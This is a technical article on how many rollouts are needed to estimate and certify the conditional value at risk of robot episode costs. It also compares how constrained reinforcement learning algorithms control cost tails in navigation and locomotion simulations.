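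A sample with no costly episodes is the hardest case because it contains no information about how high the cost might be. If policy C's costly event never appears in 100 rollouts, the evaluator can conclude that at most 2.95% of episodes have any cost, but can only assume that their cost is no higher than the cost ceiling. That ceiling is 1,000 in the locomotion tasks, so the mean could be as high as 0.0295 × 1,000 = 29.5, which is over the budget of 25. It takes 119 rollouts without any cost to prove in this way that even the mean is within budget.

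## How many rollouts conditional value at risk needs

Estimating CVaR takes more rollouts than estimating the mean, because CVaR depends on how costly the worst episodes are, and only a share α of the rollouts provides that information. An evaluator who reports a CVaR has to deal with three problems separately. The estimate may be noisy, varying widely between evaluations of the same policy. It may also be biased, so that its average over many evaluations is below the true value. Finally, even an accurate estimate does not guarantee that the true CVaR is within budget.

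### Noise

The plain estimator is the one that averages the αn largest costs. Gribkova, Su and Wang (2026), in *Asymptotic Expansion and Bounds for the Bias of Empirical Tail Value-at-Risk*, split its error into an ordinary average and a correction:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(W_i-\mathbb{E}[W]\big)-R_n,\qquad W_i=\max(C_i,q_\alpha),\quad R_n\ge 0 .$$

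W_i equals the episode's cost if that exceeds the tail quantile, and the quantile otherwise, so only the tail episodes contribute variation. In a large sample the correction R_n is usually negligible next to the average, whose variance is Var(W)/(nα²). Writing W as q_α plus the overshoot (C − q_α)₊ and working out the variance of the overshoot gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(C\mid\text{tail})+(1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-q_\alpha)^2}{n\alpha}.$$

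Here "tail" means exactly the worst share α of episodes, including as many tied episodes as needed to fill it. The first term in the numerator is the spread of costs within the tail. The second arises because the number of episodes beyond the quantile varies from sample to sample. The denominator nα is the expected number of tail episodes, so 1,000 rollouts at α = 0.1 are about as informative as 100 observations.

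For policy B, half the episodes in the tail cost 0 and half cost 200, so the variance within the tail is 10,000. The second term is 0.9 × 100² = 9,000. Dividing the sum by 0.1n gives the estimate a variance of 190,000/n, so a standard error of 10 on the true CVaR of 100 requires 1,900 rollouts. For policy C, a tenth of the episodes in the tail cost 1,000 and the rest cost 0. The variance within the tail is 90,000 and the second term is still 9,000, so the estimate's variance is 990,000/n and the same precision requires 9,900 rollouts.

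Both figures correspond to just under a hundred costly episodes, 95 for B and 99 for C. When a share p of episodes costs L, p is below α and the rest cost nothing, the estimate is almost always L times the number of costly episodes divided by αn. Its relative standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}},$$

which depends only on the expected number of costly episodes, np. For an error of 10%, an evaluator needs about a hundred of them, however many harmless episodes that takes.

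CVaR is much easier to estimate when costs vary smoothly. Suppose that policy D also has a mean cost of 10, but its costs follow an exponential distribution, in which larger costs are steadily rarer. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 33.0, and about 175 rollouts are enough for a standard error of 10%. So no single number of rollouts makes every CVaR estimate reliable. The evaluator needs some idea of how rare the costly episodes are, and a first batch of rollouts may not reveal it.

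At 100 rollouts the estimates for B and C have standard errors of about 44 and 99, but a single evaluation can be more misleading than these figures suggest. The estimate for C is always a multiple of 100, because each costly episode adds 1,000/10. It is 0 in 37% of evaluations, so C wrongly appears tail-safe at d = 25 in those evaluations. B appears tail-safe if it has at most one costly episode, which happens about 4% of the time.

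The opposite error is also possible. A policy that costs 1,000 in 0.2% of episodes has a CVaR of 20 and is tail-safe. In 18% of 100-rollout evaluations, though, at least one costly episode occurs and the estimate is 100 or more. The estimate is 0 in the other 82%, so no evaluation of this size can produce one near 20.

### Bias

The plain estimator is never too high on average and is usually slightly too low. The reason lies in the formula that expresses CVaR as a minimum over trial thresholds w. For a fixed w, the sample version of the expression in braces is correct on average. The estimator, however, uses whichever threshold makes the total smallest in the particular sample, and that threshold exploits the sample's accidents. In symbols,

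$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_w \widehat{G}(w)\Big]\;\le\;\min_w \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{G}(w)\big]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha ,$$

where Ĝ(w) is the sample version of that expression. In the decomposition above, the bias is minus the average of R_n.

When costs have a continuous density f that is positive at the tail quantile, Gribkova and colleagues prove that

$$\text{bias}\;\approx\;-\frac{1-\alpha}{2n\,f(q_\alpha)} .$$

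The bias falls in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, which falls in proportion to 1/√n. The bias is larger when few episodes have a cost close to the quantile, which is usually the case for small α and for heavy-tailed distributions, where very large costs become rarer only slowly. For policy D with 100 rollouts, the formula gives a bias of −0.45, against a standard error of 4.4, so correcting the bias would barely improve the estimate.

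Gribkova and colleagues also find that when the tail contains a fractional number of episodes, counting the last episode in part, as the plain estimator does, never has a larger bias than rounding up to a whole number. This favors the estimate of 180 over 160 in the earlier example with 25 rollouts. The European Banking Authority also recommends counting the last episode in part.

When many episode costs are tied, the density condition fails and the bias depends on where the tail begins. B's tail begins well inside the large group of episodes with zero cost, so small errors in the observed frequencies leave the sample quantile at 0, and the bias at 100 rollouts is only about −0.4. The bias for C is even smaller. An estimate can therefore be nearly unbiased and still be 0 more than a third of the time.

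Policy A is different because its tail begins exactly where the cost jumps from 0 to 100. In 100 rollouts with k costly episodes, the estimate is 10 × min(k, 10). It is 70 when k is 7 but only 100 when k is 13, because the tail holds only ten episodes. Having fewer than ten costly episodes lowers the estimate, but having more than ten does not raise it, so the average is about 88.

| 100 rollouts, α = 0.1 | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
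|---|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average estimate | 88 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 17 | 43 | 99 |
| Chance of an estimate of 25 or less | 0.2% | 4% | 37% |

(Author's own arithmetic, from the binomial distribution.)

The normal approximation fails for policy A at any sample size. Both 0 and 100 qualify as the quantile, and at 100 rollouts the variance formula gives a standard error of 30 if the evaluator uses 0 but a standard error of zero if the evaluator uses 100. The estimate never exceeds the true value, and its bias is about −120/√n, which is still −1.2 after 10,000 rollouts. These underestimates rarely change the verdict at a budget of 25, but at a budget of 90, policy A would appear tail-safe in 45% of 100-rollout evaluations.

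In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) give a theorem on normally distributed errors that requires a "positive quantile margin", meaning that the tail must begin strictly inside a group of tied outcomes. A violates this condition, and they warn that the normal limit can fail when the margin is zero. The theorem also holds for one fixed model at a time, not uniformly over ever rarer events. It therefore guarantees that the errors eventually become normal, but gives no sample size at which this happens for a policy like C.

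The choice of α can create A's difficulty for other policies, even though few fail in exactly 10% of episodes. At α = 0.01, policy C's tail begins at the jump from 0 to 1,000. The estimate from 100 rollouts is then the worst observed cost, which averages 634, while the true CVaR is 1,000. A failure rate close to α has a similar effect in a small sample.

### A guarantee from the whole distribution

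These calculations don't give an evaluator a guarantee, because each assumes a known cost distribution. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives an upper bound on CVaR that requires only a sample and a cost ceiling. Vincent and colleagues restate the bound more simply as their Theorem 3 and give a new proof.

CVaR is an average of quantiles, so an upper bound on every quantile at once gives an upper bound on CVaR. Bounding one quantile at a time does not suffice, since with many separate bounds some would probably fail. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, solves this by limiting the error of the whole distribution function. Let F̂(x) be the share of sampled episodes that cost at most x. For δ up to 0.5, with probability at least 1 − δ,

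$$F(x)\ge\widehat F(x)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }x,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

In other words, the sample overstates the share of episodes below any given cost by at most ε. The worst distribution consistent with this is easy to construct. Remove the cheapest share ε of the sample and put the same share at the cost ceiling U. The CVaR of this altered sample is the bound:

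$$\overline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\Big[\varepsilon U+\Big(\frac kn-\varepsilon-(1-\alpha)\Big)C_{(k)}+\frac1n\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}C_{(i)}\Big].$$

Here k is the smallest rank for which the middle weight is not negative. The first term is the share moved to the ceiling, the sum covers the costliest real episodes, and the middle term adds part of one more episode to fill the tail. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) derives the same bound as a special case of a more general theorem, which also compares the true distribution with a more pessimistic one.

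With 100 rollouts at 95% confidence, ε is 0.122, so the construction moves about twelve episodes to the ceiling. The worst tenth contains only ten. The whole tail now consists of invented disasters, and the bound equals the ceiling, whatever the rollouts showed. For the bound to carry any information, ε must be less than α, which means

$$n>\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}.$$

At 95% confidence, the minimum is 150 rollouts for α = 0.1, 600 for α = 0.05 and about 15,000 for α = 0.01. Making α ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many rollouts for conditional value at risk, compared with ten times as many for the tail quantile. With only slightly more rollouts than the minimum, the bound is still almost as high as the ceiling.

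The bound also tightens slowly as rollouts are added beyond the minimum. Suppose that 10,000 rollouts of policy C contain 100 costly episodes, as expected. The estimate is then exactly 100. Computing the bound moves another 122 episodes to the cost ceiling, so the worst thousand contain 222 costly episodes and the bound is 222.

The ceiling is necessary because, as Vincent and colleagues note, without some limit on the tail, a small probability of an arbitrarily high cost can make any claimed bound on CVaR false. For example, a policy that costs L in 0.2% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of L/50 at α = 0.1. In 13.5% of evaluations with 1,000 rollouts, the costly event never occurs and the sample looks like that of a harmless policy. Whatever finite bound the evaluator claims from such a sample, L/50 exceeds it if L is large enough. The bound is then wrong in 13.5% of evaluations,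 more than the 5% allowed.

The upper bound depends on the highest possible cost but not on the lowest. Thomas and Learned-Miller's paper said that it did not depend on the highest. Thomas (2020) corrects this error in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* and thanks Joe Vincent for finding it.

The errata also compare the bound with one that Brown published in 2007. Brown's grows more slowly as α shrinks, in proportion to 1/√α instead of 1/α, so neither is always tighter. Thomas and Learned-Miller found theirs significantly tighter in most of their experiments. Brown's requires a continuous distribution with both an upper and a lower limit. The continuity requirement excludes episode costs with many ties at zero, so Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound seems generally better suited to robot evaluation.

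If a task has a time limit and a bounded penalty per step, multiplying the maximum number of steps by the maximum penalty gives an upper bound on the cost. If the cost has no natural limit, Vincent and colleagues suggest clipping it at a chosen value. The guarantee then covers only the clipped cost, which may be a serious limitation. Clipping policy C's costs at 100 would reduce its CVaR from 100 to 10, so it would qualify as tail-safe even though the robot's behavior hadn't changed.

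### Certifying a policy that has shown no cost

Consider the most favorable case, in which no rollout has any cost. The ceiling is 1,000, α is 0.1, and the evaluator wants to prove at 95% confidence that CVaR is at most 25. Every real cost in the formula is zero, so the bound is just εU/α. To be at most 25 it needs

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\alpha d}{U}=0.0025,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 0.0025^2}\approx 240{,}000 .$$

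A violation-rate bound with the limit set at zero can prove the same conclusion, at the same confidence, with about a two-hundredth of the rollouts. It bounds the probability p that an episode has any cost. Even if every such episode has the maximum cost of 1,000, CVaR is at most 1,000p/α, so showing that p is at most 0.0025 is enough. The Clopper–Pearson bound shows this after 1,197 rollouts if none of them has a cost.

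The two bounds differ because they allow for different numbers of disasters. DKW has to cover errors at every threshold at once, including near the middle of a distribution, where the observed share of episodes fluctuates most. It applies the same margin at the extreme end, where a sample with no costs leaves much less uncertainty. That margin is about 1.22√n episodes, or 600 in a sample of 240,000. The violation-rate bound allows for about three disasters, by the rule of three, however large the sample. The DKW bound therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n, and the violation-rate bound in proportion to 1/n.

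| Rollouts, none with any cost | DKW bound on CVaR | Bound from the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 (uninformative) | 295 |
| 1,000 | 387 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 122 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 39 | 0.3 |
| 240,000 | 25 | 0.1 |

(α = 0.1, ceiling 1,000, 95% confidence; author's own arithmetic.)

A lower cost ceiling reduces the number of rollouts required for both bounds, though not equally. With a ceiling of 100, the DKW bound requires about 2,400 rollouts and the violation-rate bound requires 119. Showing that an episode's cost cannot exceed 100 helps an evaluator more than running thousands of extra simulations.

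The cheap method does not require a policy with no costs at all. Setting w = ℓ in the minimum formula shows that, for any limit ℓ below the ceiling,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le \ell+\frac{(U-\ell)\,v(\ell)}{\alpha},$$

where v(ℓ) is the probability of a cost above ℓ. With ℓ = 10, the evaluator must show that at most 0.15% of episodes cost more than 10, which takes 1,976 rollouts if none does. But the evaluator must fix ℓ before looking at the results, or lower δ to allow for several candidates.

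This method's weakness is that it treats every episode above the limit as if it cost the full 1,000. In 10,000 rollouts of policy B, where 500 episodes cost 200, the violation-rate method with ℓ = 0 gives a bound of about 540, while DKW gives 222. For policy C, whose costly episodes do cost 1,000, the violation-rate bound is about 118 and the DKW bound is again 222. The violation-rate method is better when costs above the limit are rare or close to the ceiling, and DKW is better when moderate costs are common and no good limit is known beforehand.

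Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* that a single DKW band also gives simultaneous bounds on quantiles, CVaR and other measures, without dividing the permitted error among them. An evaluator can therefore publish CVaR at several values of α without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Here too, a good policy often fails the test at the minimum sample size. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 0.1% of episodes has a true CVaR of 10, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 1,197 rollouts without incurring a cost.

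### Tests of the bound and of convergence

Vincent and colleagues tested their CVaR bound the same way as their quantile bound, but on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robot followed one fixed sequence of actions over 20 time steps from a random starting state. The cost was the negative of the simulator's usual reward for moving forward with little effort, clipped at a maximum value. They compared 1,000 bounds, each computed from a fresh batch of 100 rollouts at δ = 0.2, with the CVaR of the worst 30% in 10,000 reference rollouts.

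None of the CVaR bounds that Vincent and colleagues plot fell below the true value, although δ allows up to a fifth to do so. This confirms that the bound is valid and also shows how conservative it is. They call it "somewhat loose" at 100 rollouts and use quantiles and failure probabilities in their later experiments. It was still the least conservative of the CVaR bounds they compared, though they do not claim that this holds in general.

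The test used mild settings, a 30% tail and 80% confidence. With these, the bound becomes informative at nine rollouts, and at 100 rollouts it moves nine of the thirty episodes in the tail to the ceiling. At α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, 100 rollouts would have given the ceiling every time. The test also provides little evidence about policies like C, because its cost measured performance rather than penalizing rare accidents.

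Since the experiment used one batch size, it does not show how quickly the bound tightens. Budde and colleagues report intervals for two sample sizes in statistical model checking, which estimates properties of a formal probabilistic model from random runs. They studied the lowest 30% of a quantity that cannot be negative, so zero bounded the lower tail as a cost ceiling bounds the upper one. For a model with 17 billion states, 100 runs gave an estimate of 8.90, with an interval of 4.56 to 10.14, and 1,000 runs gave 8.71, with an interval of 7.28 to 9.21. Ten times as many runs made the interval about three times narrower, as the 1/√n rule predicts regardless of the model's size.

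In another of their models, the estimate from 100 runs was 1.00, but the interval extended down to 0.55. As in the certification case, the interval had to allow for bad outcomes that did not appear in the sample.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how the error of CVaR estimates changes with the number of rollouts on robot tasks. Bourigault and colleagues measured errors on CliffWalking, a small grid world in which an agent has to walk past a cliff. For the same number of simulated steps, estimates from ordinary complete rollouts had about four times the mean squared error of estimates from the researchers' targeted sampling method. However, a grid world with so few states is a poor guide to how many rollouts a walking robot or a robot arm would need.

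### Assumptions in place of a ceiling

Some costs, such as contact force or the price of repairs, have no obvious ceiling. For these, statisticians replace the ceiling with an assumption about how fast the probability of extreme costs falls. In a light-tailed distribution, it falls at least exponentially fast. In a sub-Gaussian distribution, it falls at least as fast as in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than exponentially.

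*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) uses the DKW inequality to bound the probability that the plain estimate exceeds the true CVaR by a given amount. This probability shrinks exponentially with the number of rollouts, both for sub-Gaussian costs and for a broader light-tailed class. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) extends exponential bounds to heavy-tailed costs with an estimator that truncates extreme values, provided certain moments of the cost are bounded.

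These results show that CVaR can be estimated without a ceiling on cost, but they are hard to turn into a safety certificate. The 2018 light-tailed bound depends on the distribution's true mean, true quantile and tail-thickness parameters. An evaluator knows none of these and would have to estimate or assume them. A sample in which the costly event never occurred cannot reveal that the assumed tail is too thin. Any cost with a ceiling is automatically sub-Gaussian, but if the evaluator knows only the ceiling, the tail parameter is proportional to it and the sub-Gaussian assumption adds no information.

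A better estimator can help with noise. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the Expected Shortfall risk* (2024) proposes an estimator whose error has the best possible order at every sample size under minimal assumptions, and reports that it outperforms the plain estimator on a range of standard loss distributions. It also remains accurate if someone corrupts a small share of the data. This robustness calls for some caution in robot safety, because one real disaster in 100 rollouts can look just like one corrupted record.

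### Bootstrap intervals

Evaluators who want an interval without choosing a ceiling or a tail model often use the bootstrap. They draw n costs at random, with replacement, from the n observed ones and compute CVaR from this new sample. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as an approximate 95% interval.

The method treats the sample as the full distribution, so no resample can contain a cost higher than the worst one observed, and the interval cannot extend above that cost. If no rollout had a cost, every resample consists of zeros and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

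For policy C this happens in 37% of 100-rollout evaluations. In nearly all the others the interval contains the true value of 100, so a nominal 95% interval is correct about 63% of the time. For policy B the same calculation gives 96%. A bootstrap interval can therefore work well when the sample contains several costly episodes, but it can't reveal that the sample contains none. Drawing more resamples doesn't fix this, but running more rollouts helps, since with 300 the chance of missing C's costly event falls to 5%.

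Using the bootstrap to correct the estimator's bias is also risky. Gribkova and colleagues found that the bootstrap sometimes estimates a positive bias, which is theoretically impossible. The correction would then lower an estimate that is already too low on average.

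## Simulation experiments on policies trained to limit mean cost

Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost tails of policies that standard algorithms had trained to limit mean cost, then tried to bring those tails within budget while keeping the robot useful. In their navigation tasks, a simple robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. In their locomotion tasks, a simulated legged robot must run under a speed limit. The budget is 25 throughout, and each CVaR is computed from 100 episodes at α = 0.1. The results are averages over training seeds, usually three.

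### Where the cost falls in navigation

The study begins with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian enforce the limit on mean cost with a Lagrange multiplier, while CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each policy update.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Share of cost in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
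| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
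| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

(One to four training seeds per row. The last column is the author's own arithmetic: α times CVaR, divided by the mean.)

None of the nine results is tail-safe, with CVaRs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of them the mean cost is also over budget, so reporting only the mean would already have shown that those policies were unsafe. Only CPO on PointGoal1 has the problem that motivates the study, with a mean cost of 19, which is within budget, and a CVaR of 139.

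The share of cost in the worst tenth of episodes rises almost steadily as return falls. The three policies with returns above 25 had violations in many episodes, and only about a quarter of their cost fell in the worst tenth. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, which earned no return, the share was 89%. Robots stuck in hazards could explain this. A robot that cuts through hazards on its way to the goal collects some cost in most episodes. One that hardly moves collects none unless it drifts into a hazard, where it may stay for hundreds of steps. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) reports that robots got stuck in a hazard early in training, but nobody has tested this explanation on the policies in the table.

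PointPush1, a task from a later part of the study, is the extreme case. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming assembled themselves, had a mean cost of 20 there and a CVaR of 204. CVaR at α = 0.1 cannot exceed ten times the mean, and the ratio here is 10.2 only because of rounding, since a mean of 20.4 would also appear as 20. More than 99% of the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes, so the CVaR adds almost nothing to the mean except that the cost was concentrated. The policy's return was −0.1, so it achieved nothing at the task.

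Limiting the mean can even make the tail worse. In one test in Yang and colleagues, a robot starts from a random position and must reach a fixed goal while avoiding a single hazard. Without any safety limit, the SAC algorithm had a mean cost of 21.7 and a CVaR of 56.5 at α = 0.1. SAC-Lagrangian, with a budget of 15, reduced the mean to 14.3 but raised the CVaR to 141.8. This CVaR is again almost ten times the mean, so the limit removed nearly all cost from nine tenths of the runs but made the rest much worse. However, the 300 test runs pool three training seeds, so one bad policy could account for most of this tail.

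### CVaR in training and CVaR in evaluation

Yang and colleagues proposed the algorithm WCSAC, short for worst-case soft actor critic, to limit CVaR during training. It trains an actor, which is the policy, together with critics, which are networks that predict what follows from an action. The cost critic predicts the mean Q and variance V of the future cost after action a in state s. If future cost were normally distributed, its CVaR would be

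$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V(s,a)},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.1 this is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. WCSAC's multiplier responds to this estimate instead of to the predicted mean.

CVaR measured on finished episodes differs from what the critic estimates. The critic discounts later costs, typically by 1% per step, so 1,000 consecutive violations count as about 100. Yang and colleagues convert the budget to match, but a violation 500 steps ahead still has less than a hundredth of the weight of an immediate one. The critic's estimate also starts from one state and one action, whereas the evaluator's measurement covers all starting positions and layouts. As in the example of the corridor and the hall, a policy can meet the limit from every starting point and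 still exceed it over all episodes combined. The critic's figure is also a prediction, so it may be wrong.

The normal approximation is one source of error. WCSAC takes it from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019), which argues that a collision penalty limits how bad an outcome can be. The paper also points out that the approximation applies to one state and action at a time, so the overall cost distribution can have several peaks even if each prediction has one. That is a fair point, but the approximation is still inaccurate when the future cost from a single state has two peaks.

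Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, compared two versions of their method on a toy problem. A spy accumulates cost on each mission and retires early after five missions if it has gathered too little information, so total cost falls into a low group and a high group. They trained both versions at α = 0.1 and measured CVaR over 10,000 episodes. CVaR exceeded the budget for the version with the normal approximation but met it for the version whose critic learns the quantiles of future cost. In a variant with roughly normal costs, both versions met the budget. The toy problem has a single action variable and no robot, but few studies check a trained policy on so many episodes.

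Another remedy is to take the training signal from finished episodes. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, object that WCSAC sets its multiplier from the critic's estimate, so a critic that underestimates the tail early in training also keeps the penalty too low. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, still uses a critic to judge individual actions but updates the multiplier from the measured CVaR of recent training episodes. They also prove that the critic's CVaR is off by at most δ/√α, or about 3.2δ at α = 0.1, where δ is the root-mean-square error of its quantiles. The bound explains why small tails are harder to learn, but nobody can compute δ without knowing the true distribution. Measuring CVaR from episodes avoids this problem, but those episodes come from a policy that is still changing and exploring.

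Keswani and colleagues report only mean cost in their benchmark results. This shows that researchers can use CVaR throughout training without publishing the CVaR of the finished policy.

### Stricter constraints on dense-hazard navigation

The standard algorithms might have failed because they limit the wrong quantity. To test this, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs with one seed each.

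Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a critic to predict whether violations will occur. In its main form, the policy maximizes return only in states the critic classifies as safe and minimizes the predicted danger in all others. In the budget-as-state family (four runs), the robot observes the fraction of its budget that remains. This fraction starts at 1 and falls by 1/25 with each violation. Once it is negative, a penalty replaces the task reward.

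The other two families use the tail of episode cost directly in training. The tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs) keeps an ordinary mean-cost critic but updates the multiplier using the costs of the last ten training episodes, taking either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The last family (nine runs) uses a critic that predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and penalizes the policy for the average of the highest quantiles.

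In all four, return fell toward zero as the penalty on cost increased, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming took full measurements of 17 trained policies on PointGoal1, including one with no constraint, and none was tail-safe. On PointButton1, the two tail-aware families had CVaRs between 200 and 420 with returns near zero. Among the families with a multiplier, return stayed high only in settings that left the multiplier near zero, and the mean costs in those settings were far over budget.

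Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards occupy the places the robot has to pass through, so any penalty strong enough to keep it out of them also stops it from doing the task. This would explain the lost return but not the high CVaR, since a robot that stayed out of the hazards would have a low CVaR even if it didn't do the task. These policies failed at the task and were still unsafe, which fits the idea that the robots got stuck in hazards.

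Part of the failure may come from the training signal. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of ten episodes is the highest of their ten costs. For policy C from the earlier examples, which has a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes, the signal would be 0 in 90% of sets of ten episodes and 1,000 in the rest. A multiplier that follows this signal would mostly decrease and occasionally jump. The experiments do not show how much of the failure comes from this problem and how much from the difficulty of the task.

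### Results at milder tail levels

Work on similar tasks is less discouraging. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) argue that limits on CVaR fail partly because they make the robot explore too cautiously to find good behavior. Their example is a maze with two routes. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 15% of episodes. The short route's mean cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, within the budget of 5, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20.

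SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten training seeds. WCSAC found the long route in six of the ten, and ORAC, the algorithm that McCarthy and colleagues propose, found it in all ten. ORAC trains several critics and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. While collecting training data, it shifts the robot's actions toward those that, given this uncertainty, might have a high reward and a low tail cost. When a guard was present in only 10% of episodes, WCSAC found the long route in three seeds and ORAC in eight.

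They also tested ORAC on versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400 steps and a cost budget of 10, and measured the CVaR of cost at α = 0.5 and 0.25 over 100 episodes for each of ten seeds. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 35.1 and CVaRs of 25.4 and 31.0, respectively. ORAC, trained at α = 0.25, had CVaRs of 7.2 and 10.0, so the mean cost of its worst quarter of episodes was within budget. Its return was 32.8, about 7% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's. WCSAC narrowly missed the budget at α = 0.25, with a CVaR of 10.6. On PointButton1, ORAC met the budget at α = 0.5 but not at 0.25.

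These figures do not contradict Tetteh and Fleming, because the episodes were shorter, training lasted five million steps instead of at most one million, and the tail was milder. ORAC's CVaR of 10.0 at α = 0.25 implies only that its CVaR at α = 0.1 is between 10 and 25, since the worst tenth of episodes cannot cost more in total than the worst quarter. It would be within the budget of 10 only if all episodes in the worst quarter cost about the same. But the results show that the tail in navigation responds to training, so the failure of the four constraint families may depend on their settings as well as on the hazards.

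### Success on locomotion

OQ-SAC adapts ORAC. It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles of discounted future cost. The policy's penalty is the average of the four highest quantiles, so it covers the worst quarter, although the evaluation measures the worst tenth. OQ-SAC keeps a form of ORAC's optimistic shift during data collection and draws a quarter of each training batch from the tenth of recorded steps with the highest cost. Tetteh and Fleming fix the multiplier by hand for each task instead of adjusting it during training.

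OQ-SAC and the two Lagrangian baselines had very different results on navigation and locomotion tasks. On four navigation tasks, none of the three produced a tail-safe result. Average returns never exceeded 8, and average CVaRs ranged from 76 to 475.

| Return / CVaR, α = 0.1 | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
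| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |

(Averages over three training seeds, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, as reported by Tetteh and Fleming.)

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in three tasks and on four of five seeds in Walker2d, where the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on every seed in Ant and Walker2d, although its training limited only the mean cost. Its failures on HalfCheetah and Hopper were visible in the mean cost, which was 308 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper. High costs were common for one HalfCheetah policy, with 85 of 200 episodes exceeding ten times the budget.

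When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail-aware part of OQ-SAC with a penalty on mean cost and left everything else unchanged, the algorithm was still tail-safe on every seed in both tasks they tested, HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, this variant's return was 1,246, compared with 877 for the full algorithm. A variant without the optimistic shift was also tail-safe. They didn't remove both parts at once, and every variant used the hand-picked multiplier, so the multiplier may matter more than either part.

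WCSAC's mixed results are hard to interpret. The study's version uses the normal approximation but fixes the multiplier at 5, whereas the original adjusts it during training. The CVaR of 180 on Hopper could therefore come from a poor approximation or from too weak a penalty. The return of −683 on Ant is unlikely to be typical, because Keswani and colleagues obtained a return of 2,846 on the same task, at a mean cost of 10.6, using WCSAC with a quantile critic.

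The successes are also less certain than the failures. A CVaR of 110 or 455, averaged from ten tail episodes per policy, is imprecise but far over a budget of 25. A CVaR of 0 means only that 100 episodes had no cost, and the true CVaR could still be as high as 295. The evaluation resets episode i with the same random seed for every policy, which makes comparisons fairer. But if those 100 episodes don't include a dangerous starting condition, adding more training seeds will not reveal it.

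### Lower mean targets

The inequality CVaR ≤ mean/α helps explain how a mean-cost penalty could control the tail. Here, a true mean of at most 2.5 guarantees tail safety. An engineer can therefore keep an ordinary mean-limiting algorithm and change its target from d to αd.

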